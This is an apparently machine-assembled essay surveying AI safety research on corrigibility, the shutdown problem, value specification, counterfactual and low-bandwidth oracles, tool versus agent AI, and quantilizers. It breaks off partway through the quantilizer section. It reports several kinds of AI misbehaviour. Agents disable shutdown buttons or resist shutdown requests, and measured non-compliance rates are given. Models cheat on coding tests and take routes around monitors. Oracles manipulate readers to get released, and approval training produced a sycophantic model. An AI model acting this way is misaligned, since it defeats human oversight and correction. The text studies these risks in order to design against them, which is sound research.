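# Designing for AI safety while corrigibility and value specification remain unsolved

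## Two unsolved problems and three questions for designs that work around them

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend. Two of its oldest problems are still unsolved in 2026. *Value specification* means stating what an AI system should pursue, in a form that developers can train it on or give it directly, so that a system optimising strongly for what was stated produces results people want. *Corrigibility* is a system's disposition to accept correction, modification and shutdown by its operators without resisting or manipulating them. Progress on either problem would make the other less urgent, because developers could tolerate mistakes in the specification if they could count on correcting the system, and would have little to correct if the specification had no mistakes.

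Researchers, companies and campaigners have therefore looked for ways to keep AI safe while both problems remain open. Some proposals would change the system itself, so that it only answers questions, optimises only moderately, plans only a short way ahead, predicts without having goals, or comes with a proof that it stays within stated limits. Others would place an untrusted system under supervision. Still others would restrict AI development as a whole, through a ceiling on measured capability, a pause by the companies, or a legal ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability in nearly every field. Whether any of these proposals avoids the need to solve the two problems depends on exactly what remains unsolved.

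### Why a good proxy goes bad

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) traces the worry about values to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who warned in 1960 that people should make quite sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they want. Nobody has managed to write down such a purpose for a general-purpose system, so developers use a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what people want. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method for chatbots, people compare pairs of answers and a second model learns to predict which they will prefer. Developers then train the chatbot to give answers that the second model scores highly.

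An imperfect proxy can stay harmless for a long time, then fail under stronger optimisation. Suppose a system can give a customer one of three answers. A routine answer has a true quality of 3 and scores 3. A careful answer has a quality of 5 and scores 5. A flattering, confident and wrong answer has a quality of 1 but scores 8 because raters like it. A weak optimiser that tries only a few answers, and never finds the flattering one, picks the careful answer. Up to this point, more optimisation appears to improve quality. A stronger optimiser finds the flattering answer and picks it because it has the highest score. The score rises from 5 to 8 while quality falls from 5 to 1. The proxy is the same in both cases, and a test on ordinary answers would have shown perfect agreement between score and quality.

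The usual name for this is Goodhart's law. Großmann cites 2023 experiments by Leo Gao and colleagues in which stronger optimisation first improved performance on a gold standard and then lowered it. He also cites a 2022 proof by Joar Skalse and colleagues that optimising a proxy can reduce the true reward unless strong conditions hold. A mild case has already reached the public. Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, cites OpenAI's 2025 report that optimising for user approval had made a model overly sycophantic. A related failure, goal misgeneralisation, can occur even with a sound reward. The system learns a different goal that happened to earn the same reward in training, then pursues it competently in situations where it differs from the intended one.

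### The shutdown example

If the goal turns out to be wrong, the natural remedy is to switch the system off and fix it. But a system built to achieve a goal usually does worse at that goal once it is off. Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong took up this difficulty in *Corrigibility* (2015), the paper that introduced the term. They wanted an agent, meaning a system that chooses actions in order to bring about outcomes, that meets five conditions. In the paraphrase by Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, these are:

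1. The agent shuts down when someone presses its shutdown button.
2. It does not stop people from pressing the button.
3. It does not press the button itself or cause anyone else to.
4. Any sub-agents or successors it builds also respect shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise it pursues its ordinary goal as well as it can.

According to Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Soares and his co-authors also framed corrigibility more broadly, asking that the system not deceive or manipulate its programmers, that it tend to repair safety measures when they break, and that it preserve the programmers' ability to correct it as it changes. The narrower *shutdown problem* is to design a useful agent that shuts down when told to and does not try to prevent or cause that instruction. Requiring the agent to be useful makes the problem hard, since an agent that did nothing would never interfere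 with its shutdown button.

Suppose an agent's only goal is to finish a task, and it scores 1 if it finishes and 0 if it doesn't. There is a 0.1 chance that the operators will shut it down before it finishes. It can disable its shutdown button, but doing so lowers its score by 0.01. If it leaves the button alone, its expected score is 0.9 × 1 = 0.90. If it disables the button, it is certain to finish and scores 1 − 0.01 = 0.99. An agent that maximises its expected score will therefore disable the button, even if it has no fear of death. More generally, for a task worth V, a shutdown chance p and a penalty c for disabling the button, the agent does better by disabling it whenever pV is greater than c. The incentive grows with the importance of the task. In the example, the agent would leave the button alone only if the chance of shutdown were below 0.01.

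One obvious repair is to give the agent a reward u for being off. Leaving the button alone is now worth 0.90 + 0.1u, which is better than disabling it if u is above 0.9. If u is above 1, however, the agent does best by pressing the button immediately (assuming that pressing is free). So u has to lie between 0.9 and 1, and this range changes with the value of the task. With u fixed at 0.95, an agent whose task becomes worth 1.2 disables the button, and an agent whose task drops to 0.8 presses it. Hudson finds the same two failures in a grid world, a toy environment where an agent walks to a target and must cross a tile that may trigger a shutdown request. The agent does best by taking a detour to block the requests if the designer forbids refusal, and by doubling back to trigger them if the designer rewards acceptance.

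Stuart Armstrong's *utility indifference*, proposed in 2010, sets the reward automatically. On shutdown the agent receives what it would have expected from carrying on, so in the example u always equals the value of the task. Leaving the button alone is then worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 1 = 1 and disabling it is worth 0.99, so the agent leaves it alone.

This removes the agent's incentive to disable the button, but it also makes a working button worth exactly as much to the agent as a broken one. If the button breaks and repairing it takes effort worth 0.01, the agent gets 0.99 for repairing it and 1 for ignoring the fault, so it ignores the fault. If a shortcut saves 0.001 of effort but cuts the button's wire, the agent takes the shortcut. If a successor without a button takes slightly less effort to build than one with a button, the agent builds the one without. The agent also gets the same value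 from pressing the button itself as from leaving it alone, so only a tie-break stops it from pressing the button. Nayebi notes more generally that techniques of this kind neutralise some shutdown incentives but ensure neither honesty nor inheritance by successors. They also don't correct the agent's goal, which is still wrong.

### Corrigibility since then

Nayebi also generalises the shutdown example. In Proposition 1, he concludes that no single reward function can meet all five conditions across a certain class of finite environments. The agent acts under uncertainty and maximises the discounted sum of a single reward, so later rewards count for less than earlier ones. An OFF action ends the agent's activity and gives a reward of 0 from then on, while a REWIRE action replaces all later rewards with a constant more than twice as large as any genuine reward. Some states are catastrophic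 for people but still have a positive reward, as can happen when the reward is only a proxy.

In the proof, OFF is worth 0, so the agent never chooses it when continuing is worth more than 0. REWIRE is worth more than any honest work. For example, if the largest genuine reward is 1, REWIRE's constant reward is 2.5, and each step counts 0.9 times as much as the step before, then honest work is worth at most 10 and REWIRE is worth 25. Finally, Nayebi adds a state with a very high reward that the agent can reach only through the catastrophic states, so the best policy goes through them. The proof assumes that shutdown is worth 0, that the agent can tamper with its rewards, and that tampered reward counts as much as genuine reward. The result no longer applies if a designer can remove one of these assumptions.

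Nayebi's own proposal gives the agent five scores in strict order of priority: deference to a human, keeping the off-switch usable, truthfulness, low impact on the world and, last, the task itself. In the one-round version, the agent can act, switch itself off, or wait for a human to approve the action. Waiting scores +1 for deference, and either alternative scores −1. The weights on the scores must be far enough apart that no gain on the task can make up for a failure to defer. If the task score can range from −1 to 1, weights of 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1 are enough in the simplest case. Waiting then totals at least 7 − 4 − 3 − 1 = −1, even if the agent lies, has the greatest possible impact and gets the worst task result. Acting without approval totals at most −7 + 4 + 1 = −2, so the agent always waits.

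The combined score, written out this way, is still one number, so splitting the reward into five parts cannot be the whole reason the design avoids the no-go result. The design seems to avoid it because the reward for deferring is larger than any reward available from the task, and because the one-round game has no REWIRE action.

Over many rounds, raising the weights is enough only for a very impatient agent, for which each step counts less than a third as much as the step before. For more patient agents, Nayebi has to clip the rewards. Developers must also supply accurate measures of truthfulness and impact. Nayebi regards this as ordinary machine learning, though a sceptic might call it value specification on a smaller scale. Deference also doesn't guarantee a good result. In Nayebi's example, a fully corrigible agent with an overseer who approves everything takes an action that causes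 a loss of 2, when shutting down would have caused a loss of only 1.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley starts from his own theorem about agents with orderly preferences. As Thorstad sets it out, if such an agent cares about results and is indifferent to whether it tampered with the button, it will reliably prevent the pressing when it prefers what happens without shutdown, and reliably cause it when it prefers what happens with shutdown. Thornley proposes to remove that preference by designing agents that compare two histories only if they have the same length. In the running example, the agent considers running to the end and being shut down early as separate cases. If it runs to the end, leaving the button alone gives 1 and disabling it gives 0.99. If it is shut down early, leaving the button alone gives 0 and a failed attempt to disable it gives −0.01. Leaving the button alone is better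 in both cases. Disabling it looked attractive earlier only because that made the long history more likely, which this agent doesn't count as an advantage.

Carissa Cullen, Thornley and colleagues reported in 2026 that agents trained along these lines in grid worlds chose almost evenly between short and long episodes and collected nearly as many coins as possible within each. Thorstad objects that choosing this way can forfeit reward. If a short episode offers 1 coin and a long one offers 100, an agent that picks between them at random averages 50.5 coins, yet it counts as perfectly useful on the researchers' measure because it collects the maximum at each length. The loss has no upper limit, since the long episode can offer any number of coins. Thorstad notes that Cullen and her colleagues are aware of this. Hudson adds the safety objection that an agent that reasons one length at a time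 treats a tiny chance of carrying on after a shutdown command as if it were guaranteed.

Hudson's own construction, the corrigibility transformation, converts nearly any goal into a corrigible version of itself. First the agent gets the power to refuse a shutdown or an update at no cost, so that costly ways of avoiding one become pointless. Then each action earns the reward it would have been worth under the original goal *if the agent had refused*, whether or not it does refuse. A small bonus, δ, for accepting breaks the tie. The agent maximises this reward one action at a time and gives no weight to later rewards, since the long-term consequences are already inside the prediction. With the numbers of the running example:

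| Choice | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the button, refuse shutdown | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Disable the button, refuse shutdown | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Disable the button, accept shutdown | 0.99 | 0.99 + δ |
| Leave the button, accept shutdown | 0.90 | 1.00 + δ |

The behaviour that scored lowest under the original goal now scores highest. Hudson proves that the new goal is corrigible and that it does not reduce performance as long as nobody requests an update. Nayebi's no-go result does not apply, because it covers only agents that give some weight to future rewards, and tampering benefits an agent only in the future.

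Hudson's proof has conditions too. The original goal must place no value on the agent's keeping that goal. For the performance result, the world must respond to the agent's actions and not to its goal. Blocking an update must have at least some downside for the agent, or the argument against blocking fails. The extension to successors assumes a known list of actions that create incorrigible agents, which Hudson does not claim to have. So far, the evidence from language models comes from prompting. Hudson gave three models coding tests that they could pass only by cheating, under a monitor that would shut them down if it caught them. When the prompt described the transformed goal, the share of runs in which models took an offered way around the monitor fell from 73% to 1%. The models still cheated in 92% of runs, because the transformation kept the original goal of passing the tests, which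 was a bad proxy.

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) measured how seven current models respond to shutdown requests with a checkable signature, in 63,000 trials. The models did not comply in 0.8% and 3.6% of trials on two sets of programming tasks, and in 1.4% of trials on recorded developer sessions. The highest rate of non-compliance for a single model on one set of tasks was 11.7%, for Qwen 3.8 27B, and it rose to 47.5% when the requests had no signature.

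Thorstad doubts that any of this supports the fears attached to it. He says arguments about existential risk depend on whether agents would resist shutdown even when continuing would lead to an existential catastrophe, which would be bad for a great many goals. Nobody has tested that case. A shutdown request also gives the agent information. Suppose the request leads the agent in the example to see a 2% chance that continuing will end in a disaster that counts as −100. Continuing is then worth 0.98 − 2 = −1.02, so stopping, at 0, is better. Thorstad compares this with his dog, which would rather eat what it has picked up but drops it when asked. He accepts that AI agents will not always do what people want, but thinks this is far from showing that they would ignore an emphatic warning of catastrophe.

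The −100 is the crucial assumption. The agent has to give the disaster a large negative value and believe the people who warn it. This requires far less than a full account of human values, but it does require part of one, and that part is missing in Nayebi's catastrophic states with positive reward. Thorstad gives good reason to be less sure that capable agents will resist shutdown by default, but he does not offer, or claim to offer, a way to build an agent that reliably stops.

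### Values in 2026

Work on value specification relies less on mathematics and more on philosophy. *The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) combines three old problems. First, facts about what people choose do not settle what they ought to choose, a point that goes back to David Hume. Second, as Isaiah Berlin argued, values such as liberty and equality have no common measure, so no single ranking can represent them all. Third, any encoding of values will eventually fit the world badly, because the system itself keeps changing the world. Spizzirri gives the example of consent, which at training time means the user's explicit approval. After years with an assistant that has built up emotional rapport, a user may approve things he would never have approved otherwise, and the old encoding cannot distinguish this from approval he would have given anyway.

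Each problem has a partial workaround, but according to Spizzirri the workarounds undermine one another. Richer data on behaviour would help with Hume's problem if the data expressed consistent values, which Berlin denied. Keeping several objectives side by side would help with Berlin's problem if the objectives kept their meaning, but their meaning shifts as the system changes the world. The problems become inescapable at what Spizzirri calls closure, when a specification stops updating from the process it governs. He argues that regular retraining does not solve this, because each round only produces a new fixed target.

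Spizzirri grants that some closed approach nobody has yet thought of might escape his argument, and that closed specifications are often adequate for tools, meaning bounded, task-specific systems under outside monitoring. His argument also counts only against capturing human values completely, which safety may not require. In his notes *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith doubts that a superintelligent system must care about people's "extrapolated volition", roughly what they would want after ideal reflection. He thinks a system that answers questions honestly would probably be enough, if people can make what an AI system does depend on the answers. If he is right, the hard part is getting honest answers rather than stating values.

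Großmann goes further than Spizzirri, at least in his title. He argues that alignment has no well-defined target, because people's values conflict, change, and may change under the influence of the AI systems that are supposed to follow them. Even with a fixed target, he argues, nobody can give general guarantees that a complex system will meet it in open-ended use. In support, he cites a 2026 result by Ayushi Agarwal that, for sufficiently expressive architectures, no algorithm can decide whether a system has a given non-trivial alignment property over all its inputs. He adds that a failure rate of one in a million still means a thousand failures in a billion uses. He also argues that well-behaved systems can add up to a badly behaved collective, so success with each system would not make society safe. In the body of the paper he concedes that developers can achieve narrow, well-specified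 objectives under restricted conditions, and that the computational results concern worst cases.

### Unsolved and impossible

Both problems are unsolved in the sense that no one has a method known to work for highly capable systems, but that does not mean they are unsolvable. Nayebi's Proposition 1 proves, under stated assumptions, that a certain kind of agent is impossible in a certain kind of environment. Hudson's construction is an example of what becomes possible when a designer drops one assumption, the weight on future rewards. Proving that corrigibility or value specification is impossible in principle would require ruling out every design, and Nayebi, Spizzirri and Großmann do not do this.

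The undecidability results come closest. Nayebi proves that no algorithm can tell, for every agent in every environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. His proof takes an arbitrary computer program and constructs an agent that violates corrigibility if and only if the program halts. A perfect test for corrigibility would therefore also be a perfect test for halting, which Alan Turing showed cannot exist. The theorem rules out a test that works for every agent, but a developer may still be able to build one particular agent and understand it well enough to tell whether it will stay corrigible, just as programmers routinely write programs they can prove will halt. Nayebi also shows that the check becomes feasible when it covers only a limited number of steps ahead.

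So the problems may still have solutions, and designs that work around them have to be judged partly by where they lead. Carlsmith's distinction between solving, handling and avoiding the alignment problem is useful here. Roughly, people have solved it if they have superintelligent agents, have not lost control to them, and can get the main benefits of what these agents can do. They have handled it if such agents exist without causing disaster, even if people can't get most of the benefits. They avoid it by not building the agents. None of this requires AI systems to share human values, and Carlsmith calls his definition of solving "somewhat deviant".

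In *What is it to solve the alignment problem*, Carlsmith observes that people who avoid the problem must prevent superintelligent agents from ever being built, or else they will eventually either handle it or fail. Handling the problem means going without some benefits, and it may not last either if a sustainable path turns out to need them.

### Three questions

The same concern lies behind the difference between a *fallback* and a *postponement*. A fallback is a design or policy that keeps risk acceptable while both problems stay open, and whose own requirements people can meet without solving them. A postponement works only for a time, or up to some level of capability, after which the same problems need solutions. It can still be a coherent plan, provided its proponents say when it ends and how they will use the time. To tell which is which, one can put three questions to any proposal:

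1. What must people still specify, or the system still accept?
2. Is the restricted system useful enough that people will choose it over an unrestricted one?
3. At what capability or date does the design stop working, and what must people have solved by then?

People have to specify any restriction they place on a system, and a system that gets around a restriction is incorrigible in the respect that matters. Proposals can therefore reintroduce the old problems in another form. For example, Nayebi's agent needs a measure of impact, and Hudson's needs a list of the actions that create incorrigible successors. This is not an objection if the remaining task is much easier than the original one, which has to be judged case by case. "Never send a message outside this network" is easier to state and check than "act in humanity's interest", though someone still has to define what counts as a message.

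The second question is about incentives. Thorstad uses the term "safety tax" for performance given up for safety, and the tax is heavy for the agent that averages 50.5 coins when 100 were on offer. A developer with no competitors might accept that loss. A developer in a race may not, and then the design protects only those who would have been careful anyway. The tax can also be smaller than it looks, because the fair comparison is with how an unrestricted system really behaves, and an agent that carries on after its owner has told it to stop is a worse product even if it causes no catastrophe.

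On the third question, some designs work only while the system is too weak to get around them, so they stop being reliable above some level of capability, even if no one has measured that level. Others rely on an agreement and last only as long as the parties keep to it. A company's pause in training, for instance, may end when a rival catches up. The second half of the question matters as much as the first, because a two-year delay is very useful if researchers spend it testing something like Hudson's transformation in the training of large models, but does little good if everyone waits and then resumes with the same proxies and the same unreliable off-switch.

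## Systems that only answer questions

The simplest restriction is to let an AI system only answer questions. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom analysed such a system, which they called an oracle, in *Thinking inside the box* (2012). An oracle has no robot arms, bank account or internet connection, and people decide what to do with its answers. The three thought it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but still potentially dangerous, because a system that earns rewards can choose answers for the effects they will have.

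### How an answer becomes an action

Suppose a bank has a 5% chance of failing this month. A regulator asks an oracle whether it will fail, publishes the answer, and later gives the oracle 1 point if the answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. If the oracle answers "survive", depositors relax and the bank has a 97% chance of surviving. If it answers "fail", depositors rush to withdraw their money and the bank fails. Answering "survive" earns 0.97 points on average and answering "fail" earns 1, so an oracle that maximises its score answers "fail" and ruins a bank that would almost certainly have survived.

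The regulator wanted to know about the world but rewarded accuracy, which is only a proxy for that. Better confinement wouldn't have helped, since the damage came through the one channel the oracle was supposed to have. In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) assume an arbitrarily intelligent system in a perfect box. They suppose that at least one possible answer would trick, bribe or blackmail people into releasing the system, and that it gets the highest possible reward if released. Under these assumptions, an ordinary oracle gives that answer whatever the question. Nobody knows how easily a real system could manipulate its readers. Armstrong and O'Rourke assume the worst because a design that is safe in the hardest case should also be safe in easier ones.

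### The counterfactual oracle

Their main remedy is to reward the oracle only when nobody reads its answer. After the oracle has answered, a random device occasionally triggers an *erasure*. People then never see the answer. An automatic system stores it, waits for the outcome, and scores the answer against what happened. When there is no erasure, the oracle shuts down with a reward of 0, and only afterwards do people read what it wrote. The reward is therefore

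reward = I(E) × S(answer, later observation),

where E is the erasure, I(E) is 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, and S is a proper scoring rule, meaning a score whose average is highest when the oracle reports the true expected value. Minus the squared error is a common choice. At an erasure rate of 1%, a batch of 1,000 questions gives about 10 scored answers and 990 that people can use.

In the bank example, depositors can react only in the 990 episodes that give no reward. In the 10 scored episodes, the chance of failure is 5% whatever the oracle answered. Reporting 5% gives an average squared error of 0.0475 and reporting 100% gives 0.95, so the oracle reports 5%. The low erasure rate doesn't affect this choice, because it shrinks every expected reward by the same factor. An answer that persuades someone to release the oracle also gets no reward, because the reward for any answer that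 someone reads is fixed at 0 before they read it.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea with a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the forecast, the companies earned between 0 and 25. If investors saw it, a company earned 70% of what it would otherwise have earned plus 60% of the forecast. For a company that would earn 6 if left alone, two forecasts are worth comparing:

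| Forecast | Profit if unread | Squared error if unread | Profit if read | Squared error if read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 0 | 7.8 | 3.24 |
| 10.5 | 6 | 20.25 | 10.5 | 0 |

A forecaster scored on its published forecasts gets its best score by forecasting 10.5, which investors then make true by acting on it. The counterfactual oracle, which is scored only on forecasts nobody reads, gets its best score by forecasting 6. In the experiment, the network's error fell to zero on unread forecasts but not on published ones.

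An oracle that predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer will be slightly wrong about the world in which people do read it, and users have to work out how their reaction will change things. For some questions, this is the kind of answer they need. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that people who ask about future risks want self-negating predictions, which tell them what will happen if nobody acts so that they can act. An oracle scored on what happened after a warning would have an incentive to avoid warnings that work, because preventing the harm would make its prediction wrong.

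*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) shows why the incentive disappears. Its diagram places the actual world beside one where nobody reads the oracle's answer, with arrows from causes to effects. The oracle's reward depends only on the unread world, so the oracle gains nothing by influencing the actual world.

### What the design assumes

The erasure has to be random, outside the oracle's influence, and impossible for the oracle to predict. If the oracle could tell in advance which answers would be erased, it might answer honestly in the 10 scored episodes and in any way at all in the other 990, without changing its scores. The automatic scorer needs protection too, because it processes the answer even when no person does, and text that corrupted it could score higher than any forecast.

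The oracle must also give no weight to rewards from later questions. Otherwise it could use its 990 unscored answers to make the scored questions easier to answer, for instance by steering users towards easy questions or by making the world more predictable. Armstrong and O'Rourke add a rule that users must not ask a second oracle the same question after an erasure. If the first oracle expects them to, it will predict a world in which people read the second oracle's answer, and self-fulfilling forecasts become possible again.

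All this assumes that the oracle maximises the reward its designers wrote down. Goal misgeneralisation could instead produce one that values its own release for its own sake, and seeks it even when release earns no reward. The design therefore reduces value specification to the much smaller task of writing a scoring rule for forecasts, but leaves open how to make a system pursue a high score. The non-profit LawZero hopes to avoid this difficulty with a predictor that has no goals. An oracle must also accept shutdown after every answer, but this is easier to achieve than for most agents, because no reward can follow the answer and the oracle has nothing to gain by staying on.

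The scoring rule also limits what people can ask. They can ask about a share price, a laboratory measurement or an election result, or request a mathematical proof that a computer can check. In an example from Armstrong and O'Rourke, they ask whether a medical treatment will work. The answer is informative only if doctors still test the treatment after an erasure, without having seen the forecast. Complicated plans are much harder to request, because scoring a plan would require someone to carry it out without reading it. People may also be unable to observe whether a policy is wise, or whether a method would keep a superintelligence safe, until it is too late to use the answer.

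Erasures also have drawbacks. If 1% of answers are erased, 1% of the warnings are lost, and the users can't ask again. Learning is also slow, because getting 500 scored answers takes about 50,000 questions, and a forecast three months ahead takes three months to score. The design in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* avoids losing answers because its erasures happen only in the planning world, a model that the system uses to choose its output. That design's safety presumably depends more heavily on the system actually planning in that model.

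### The low-bandwidth oracle

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design lets people read every answer but limits the oracle to a small set of possible answers. In the extreme case, it can only answer yes or no. Otherwise, the designers either list answers that they believe cannot lead to the oracle's release, or estimate how long a dangerous message would have to be and allow only shorter ones. A limit of 5 bits, for instance, allows 32 different answers.

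Self-fulfilling forecasts remain possible because people always read the answer. A one-bit answer to the regulator's question was enough to ruin the bank. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions whose best answer would be the same if the oracle had left the answer blank. The bank question fails this test because "survive" would have been right 95% of the time if the answer had been blank, but "fail" is the better answer once people read the oracle's reply.

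Longer answers are difficult to assemble safely from short ones. Two 5-bit answers from two oracles make 1,024 combinations, but the designers have checked only the 32 possible single answers. If both oracles receive their rewards after people have read the complete message, each can contribute half of a message that gets them both released. The safe procedure is to check the first half, reward the first oracle and shut it down before starting the second. This works only for questions whose parts people can verify separately.

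The low-bandwidth oracle can help with decisions that the counterfactual oracle can't score. Suppose a foundation wants to know which research project on a list is most likely to succeed. It can fund the oracle's choice and another project picked at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better its choice turned out. The foundation's judgement may be entirely subjective. This makes the question easy to ask, but it brings back a proxy, because the reward depends on the foundation's opinion of the projects. The oracle can't add a flattering sales pitch, but it can still pick the project that will look best when the foundation assesses it.

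Armstrong and O'Rourke believe their designs could work for anything from weak predictors to superintelligence. For the low-bandwidth version, this depends on estimating how short a dangerous message can be. A more capable system could probably manipulate people with fewer words, so the list of safe answers would shrink as capability grew. People would also want to ask it harder questions, which need longer answers.

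### Tools and agents

Holden Karnofsky, then co-director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, thought the whole discussion of boxed oracles started from a mistaken premise. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012) he criticised the organisation where Eliezer Yudkowsky worked, which hoped to give a very powerful AI a "Friendly" utility function, a precise statement of what it should maximise. Karnofsky preferred to build tools, and he put the chance of disaster with such a function above 90% even if a hundred of the world's best-qualified people had checked it.

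Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. The user can change the settings, ask for another route or ignore the advice. According to Karnofsky, tools and agents both start by calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given the available data. An agent then executes that action, while a tool displays it along with its likely consequences and the alternatives. He argued that programmers can nearly always separate calculation from execution and so leave execution out, and that neither calculating nor displaying an action gives the program a reason to deceive anyone. He expected general AI to be developed as a tool by default, and thought such a tool might help people solve the problem of Friendly AI.

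Yudkowsky answered in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012) that the display step hides much of the difficulty. Google Maps can draw its answer as a line on a map, but the reasons behind a chess computer's move may be a tree of billions of positions. If a system proposes a DNA sequence whose protein cures cancer, people may be unable to check even that the protein will fold as predicted. If the designers then require that users understand the plan, the program has to choose among explanations by their effect on the user's beliefs.

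In an example Yudkowsky borrowed from a reader, a patient asks a system for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and it answers that he will certainly die of it soon. The patient then kills himself. The system's prediction was accurate, and it got rid of the disease at no cost. If the designers instead reward the system for good outcomes, it may tell people falsehoods that lead to those outcomes. If they reward it for making people happy, it may persuade them to take drugs.

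Karnofsky can reply that all these systems choose their words for their effects, which his definition rules out. The question is then whether a program can explain a very complicated plan usefully without choosing explanations by how people respond to them. Present chatbots don't show that it can. Training on people's ratings favours whatever wording raters like, as OpenAI's sycophantic model showed, so a chatbot that only answers questions may still not be a tool in Karnofsky's sense. His definition remains a good specification for a safer system.

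### The pressure to let tools act

Even a perfect tool has to compete with software that acts on its own. Yudkowsky pointed out that most software already acts without asking: a computer reallocates its memory, a car adjusts its fuel mix, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. A system administrator commenting on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* said that he usually starts by writing a program that answers a question, and once it answers reliably, he lets it act with as little human input as possible.

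The writer Gwern Branwen developed this into a general prediction in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016, with later additions). The economic half of his argument rests on Amdahl's law, which limits how much a process can gain from speeding up one part of it. Suppose a program needs 60 minutes to draft a piece of work and a person needs 10 minutes to approve it. Removing the person saves 10 of the 70 minutes, or 14%. If the program becomes 60 times faster, the job takes 11 minutes, and removing the person saves 10 of them, or 91%. Human approval therefore takes up a larger share of the total time as the AI gets faster. People may also stop improving the results. In "advanced chess", where human players worked with chess programs, Gwern reports that by about 2007 human mistakes decided more and more games.

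Gwern also argues that agents will give better answers than tools. A system that can choose which data to study, how long to think and when to consult other software will learn more efficiently than one that processes whatever it receives. In principle, an agent can always match a tool by choosing only to communicate, so the best agent should do at least as well as the best tool. This assumes that the agent has learned when acting doesn't help. The argument also considers only performance, so a buyer who is worried about accidents could still prefer the tool. Gwern grants that regulation, or fear of rare disasters, may slow or even stop the adoption of agents.

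*Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?* treats the disagreement as something that can be tested against events. For a few years after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, events seemed to support Karnofsky's view, because the most general AI systems mostly answered questions and people decided what to do next. That changed in 2025. In January OpenAI released Operator, which used a web browser to fill in forms and place orders, and in February Anthropic released Claude Code, which edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. Both asked for approval at certain steps, but Claude Code has a setting that skips the requests. By 2026 researchers took this kind of use for granted. Biyani and colleagues, and Hudson, ran their shutdown tests on models doing programming tasks.

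This is good evidence for Gwern's economic argument. It is weaker evidence that agents are inherently more intelligent, since developers often use the same underlying model for a chatbot and an agent. This reuse also supports Karnofsky's claim that execution is separable, because the same model can print a command or run it, and many users would rather it ran the command.

Karnofsky had considered that people might build agents to get ahead of their rivals. He replied that anyone so reckless would also ignore a theory of Friendly AI, and that the right response was security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. He may be right about reckless developers, but his answer means that tools are not enough unless someone also prevents people from building agents, which is why some campaigners want laws that would permit only tools.

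### Could a weak system end the danger?

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky objected more broadly that a safe system that does little does not stop a less careful developer from building a dangerous one soon afterwards. He therefore thinks the first developers of general AI would have to use it for a "pivotal act", one large step that prevents everyone else from building an unaligned AI that destroys the world. His example is burning all GPUs, the chips that run AI systems, though he says he doesn't advocate this and uses it only to show roughly how much power such an act would take.

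Yudkowsky thinks no weak system could carry out the act needed to stop rivals. If the act required only human abilities, people could do it today. They can't, because the rivals are about as capable as they are and don't want to be stopped. The act must therefore require abilities that people lack, and a system with those abilities would be too capable for weakness to keep it safe. Yudkowsky applies this argument to systems that only answer questions, too. He thinks a system much smarter than people could probably escape their control just by producing outputs that they look at.

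The counterfactual oracle partly answers the last point, because its reward gives it no reason to manipulate its readers. But it also illustrates the rest of his argument, because it can't supply a plan for a pivotal act. Scoring such a plan would require someone to carry it out when nobody had read it.

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied later that year in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He agreed that catastrophically risky systems could exist soon, probably without a strong consensus about the danger, and that powerful AI might well disempower humanity deliberately and irreversibly. He disagreed that safety depends on a single act. He argued that limited systems could greatly speed up research, including alignment research, and could help demonstrate the risks convincingly. Many such contributions might shorten the dangerous period even if none would end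 it alone.

Yudkowsky has not proved that weak pivotal acts are impossible. His argument is that no one has found one and that there is no reason one should exist. Christiano's alternative requires AI to become useful for alignment research before it becomes too dangerous to use. Steady progress doesn't guarantee that order. If systems can escape control before they can solve alignment problems, gradual improvement only delays the danger.

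An oracle could help at the useful end of that range. Researchers might ask a counterfactual oracle in how many of 1,000 test runs a model trained with Hudson's transformation will resist shutdown. This question is suitable because a computer can run the tests and score the forecast. If the forecasts proved accurate, the researchers could screen hundreds of training methods and test only the most promising. Using the oracle this way postpones building an agent while researchers look for a training method that works. Its value depends on whether they find one before someone else releases an agent that needs it. Yudkowsky expects five other developers to have a world-destroying capability within two years of the first.

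## Limiting how hard a system optimises

Questions that a machine can score cover only a small part of the work people want from AI. A different restriction lets a system choose whole plans, and even carry them out, but limits how hard it searches for the best one. In the earlier example of three answers to a customer, the weak optimiser did well only because it happened not to find the flattering answer. A designer needs a way to get the same result on purpose.

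An early idea was *satisficing*, in which an agent takes the first action whose score passes some threshold. But that action can still be extreme. For example, building a second agent that maximises the score would pass almost any threshold. In 2015 Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed a more precise limit, the *quantilizer*.

### How a quantilizer chooses

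A quantilizer needs a proxy to score plans and a *base distribution*, meaning the range of actions, with their probabilities, that a trusted but unambitious source such as a human would take. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes it, the system then works in three steps:

1. It draws many possible plans from the base distribution.
2. It ranks them by their expected score on the proxy.
3. It keeps the top fraction, q, and picks one of those plans at random.

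With 1,000 equally likely plans and q = 0.01, a quantiliser picks one of the best 10. If q is 1, it samples from the whole base distribution, and as q approaches 0, it behaves increasingly like a maximiser.

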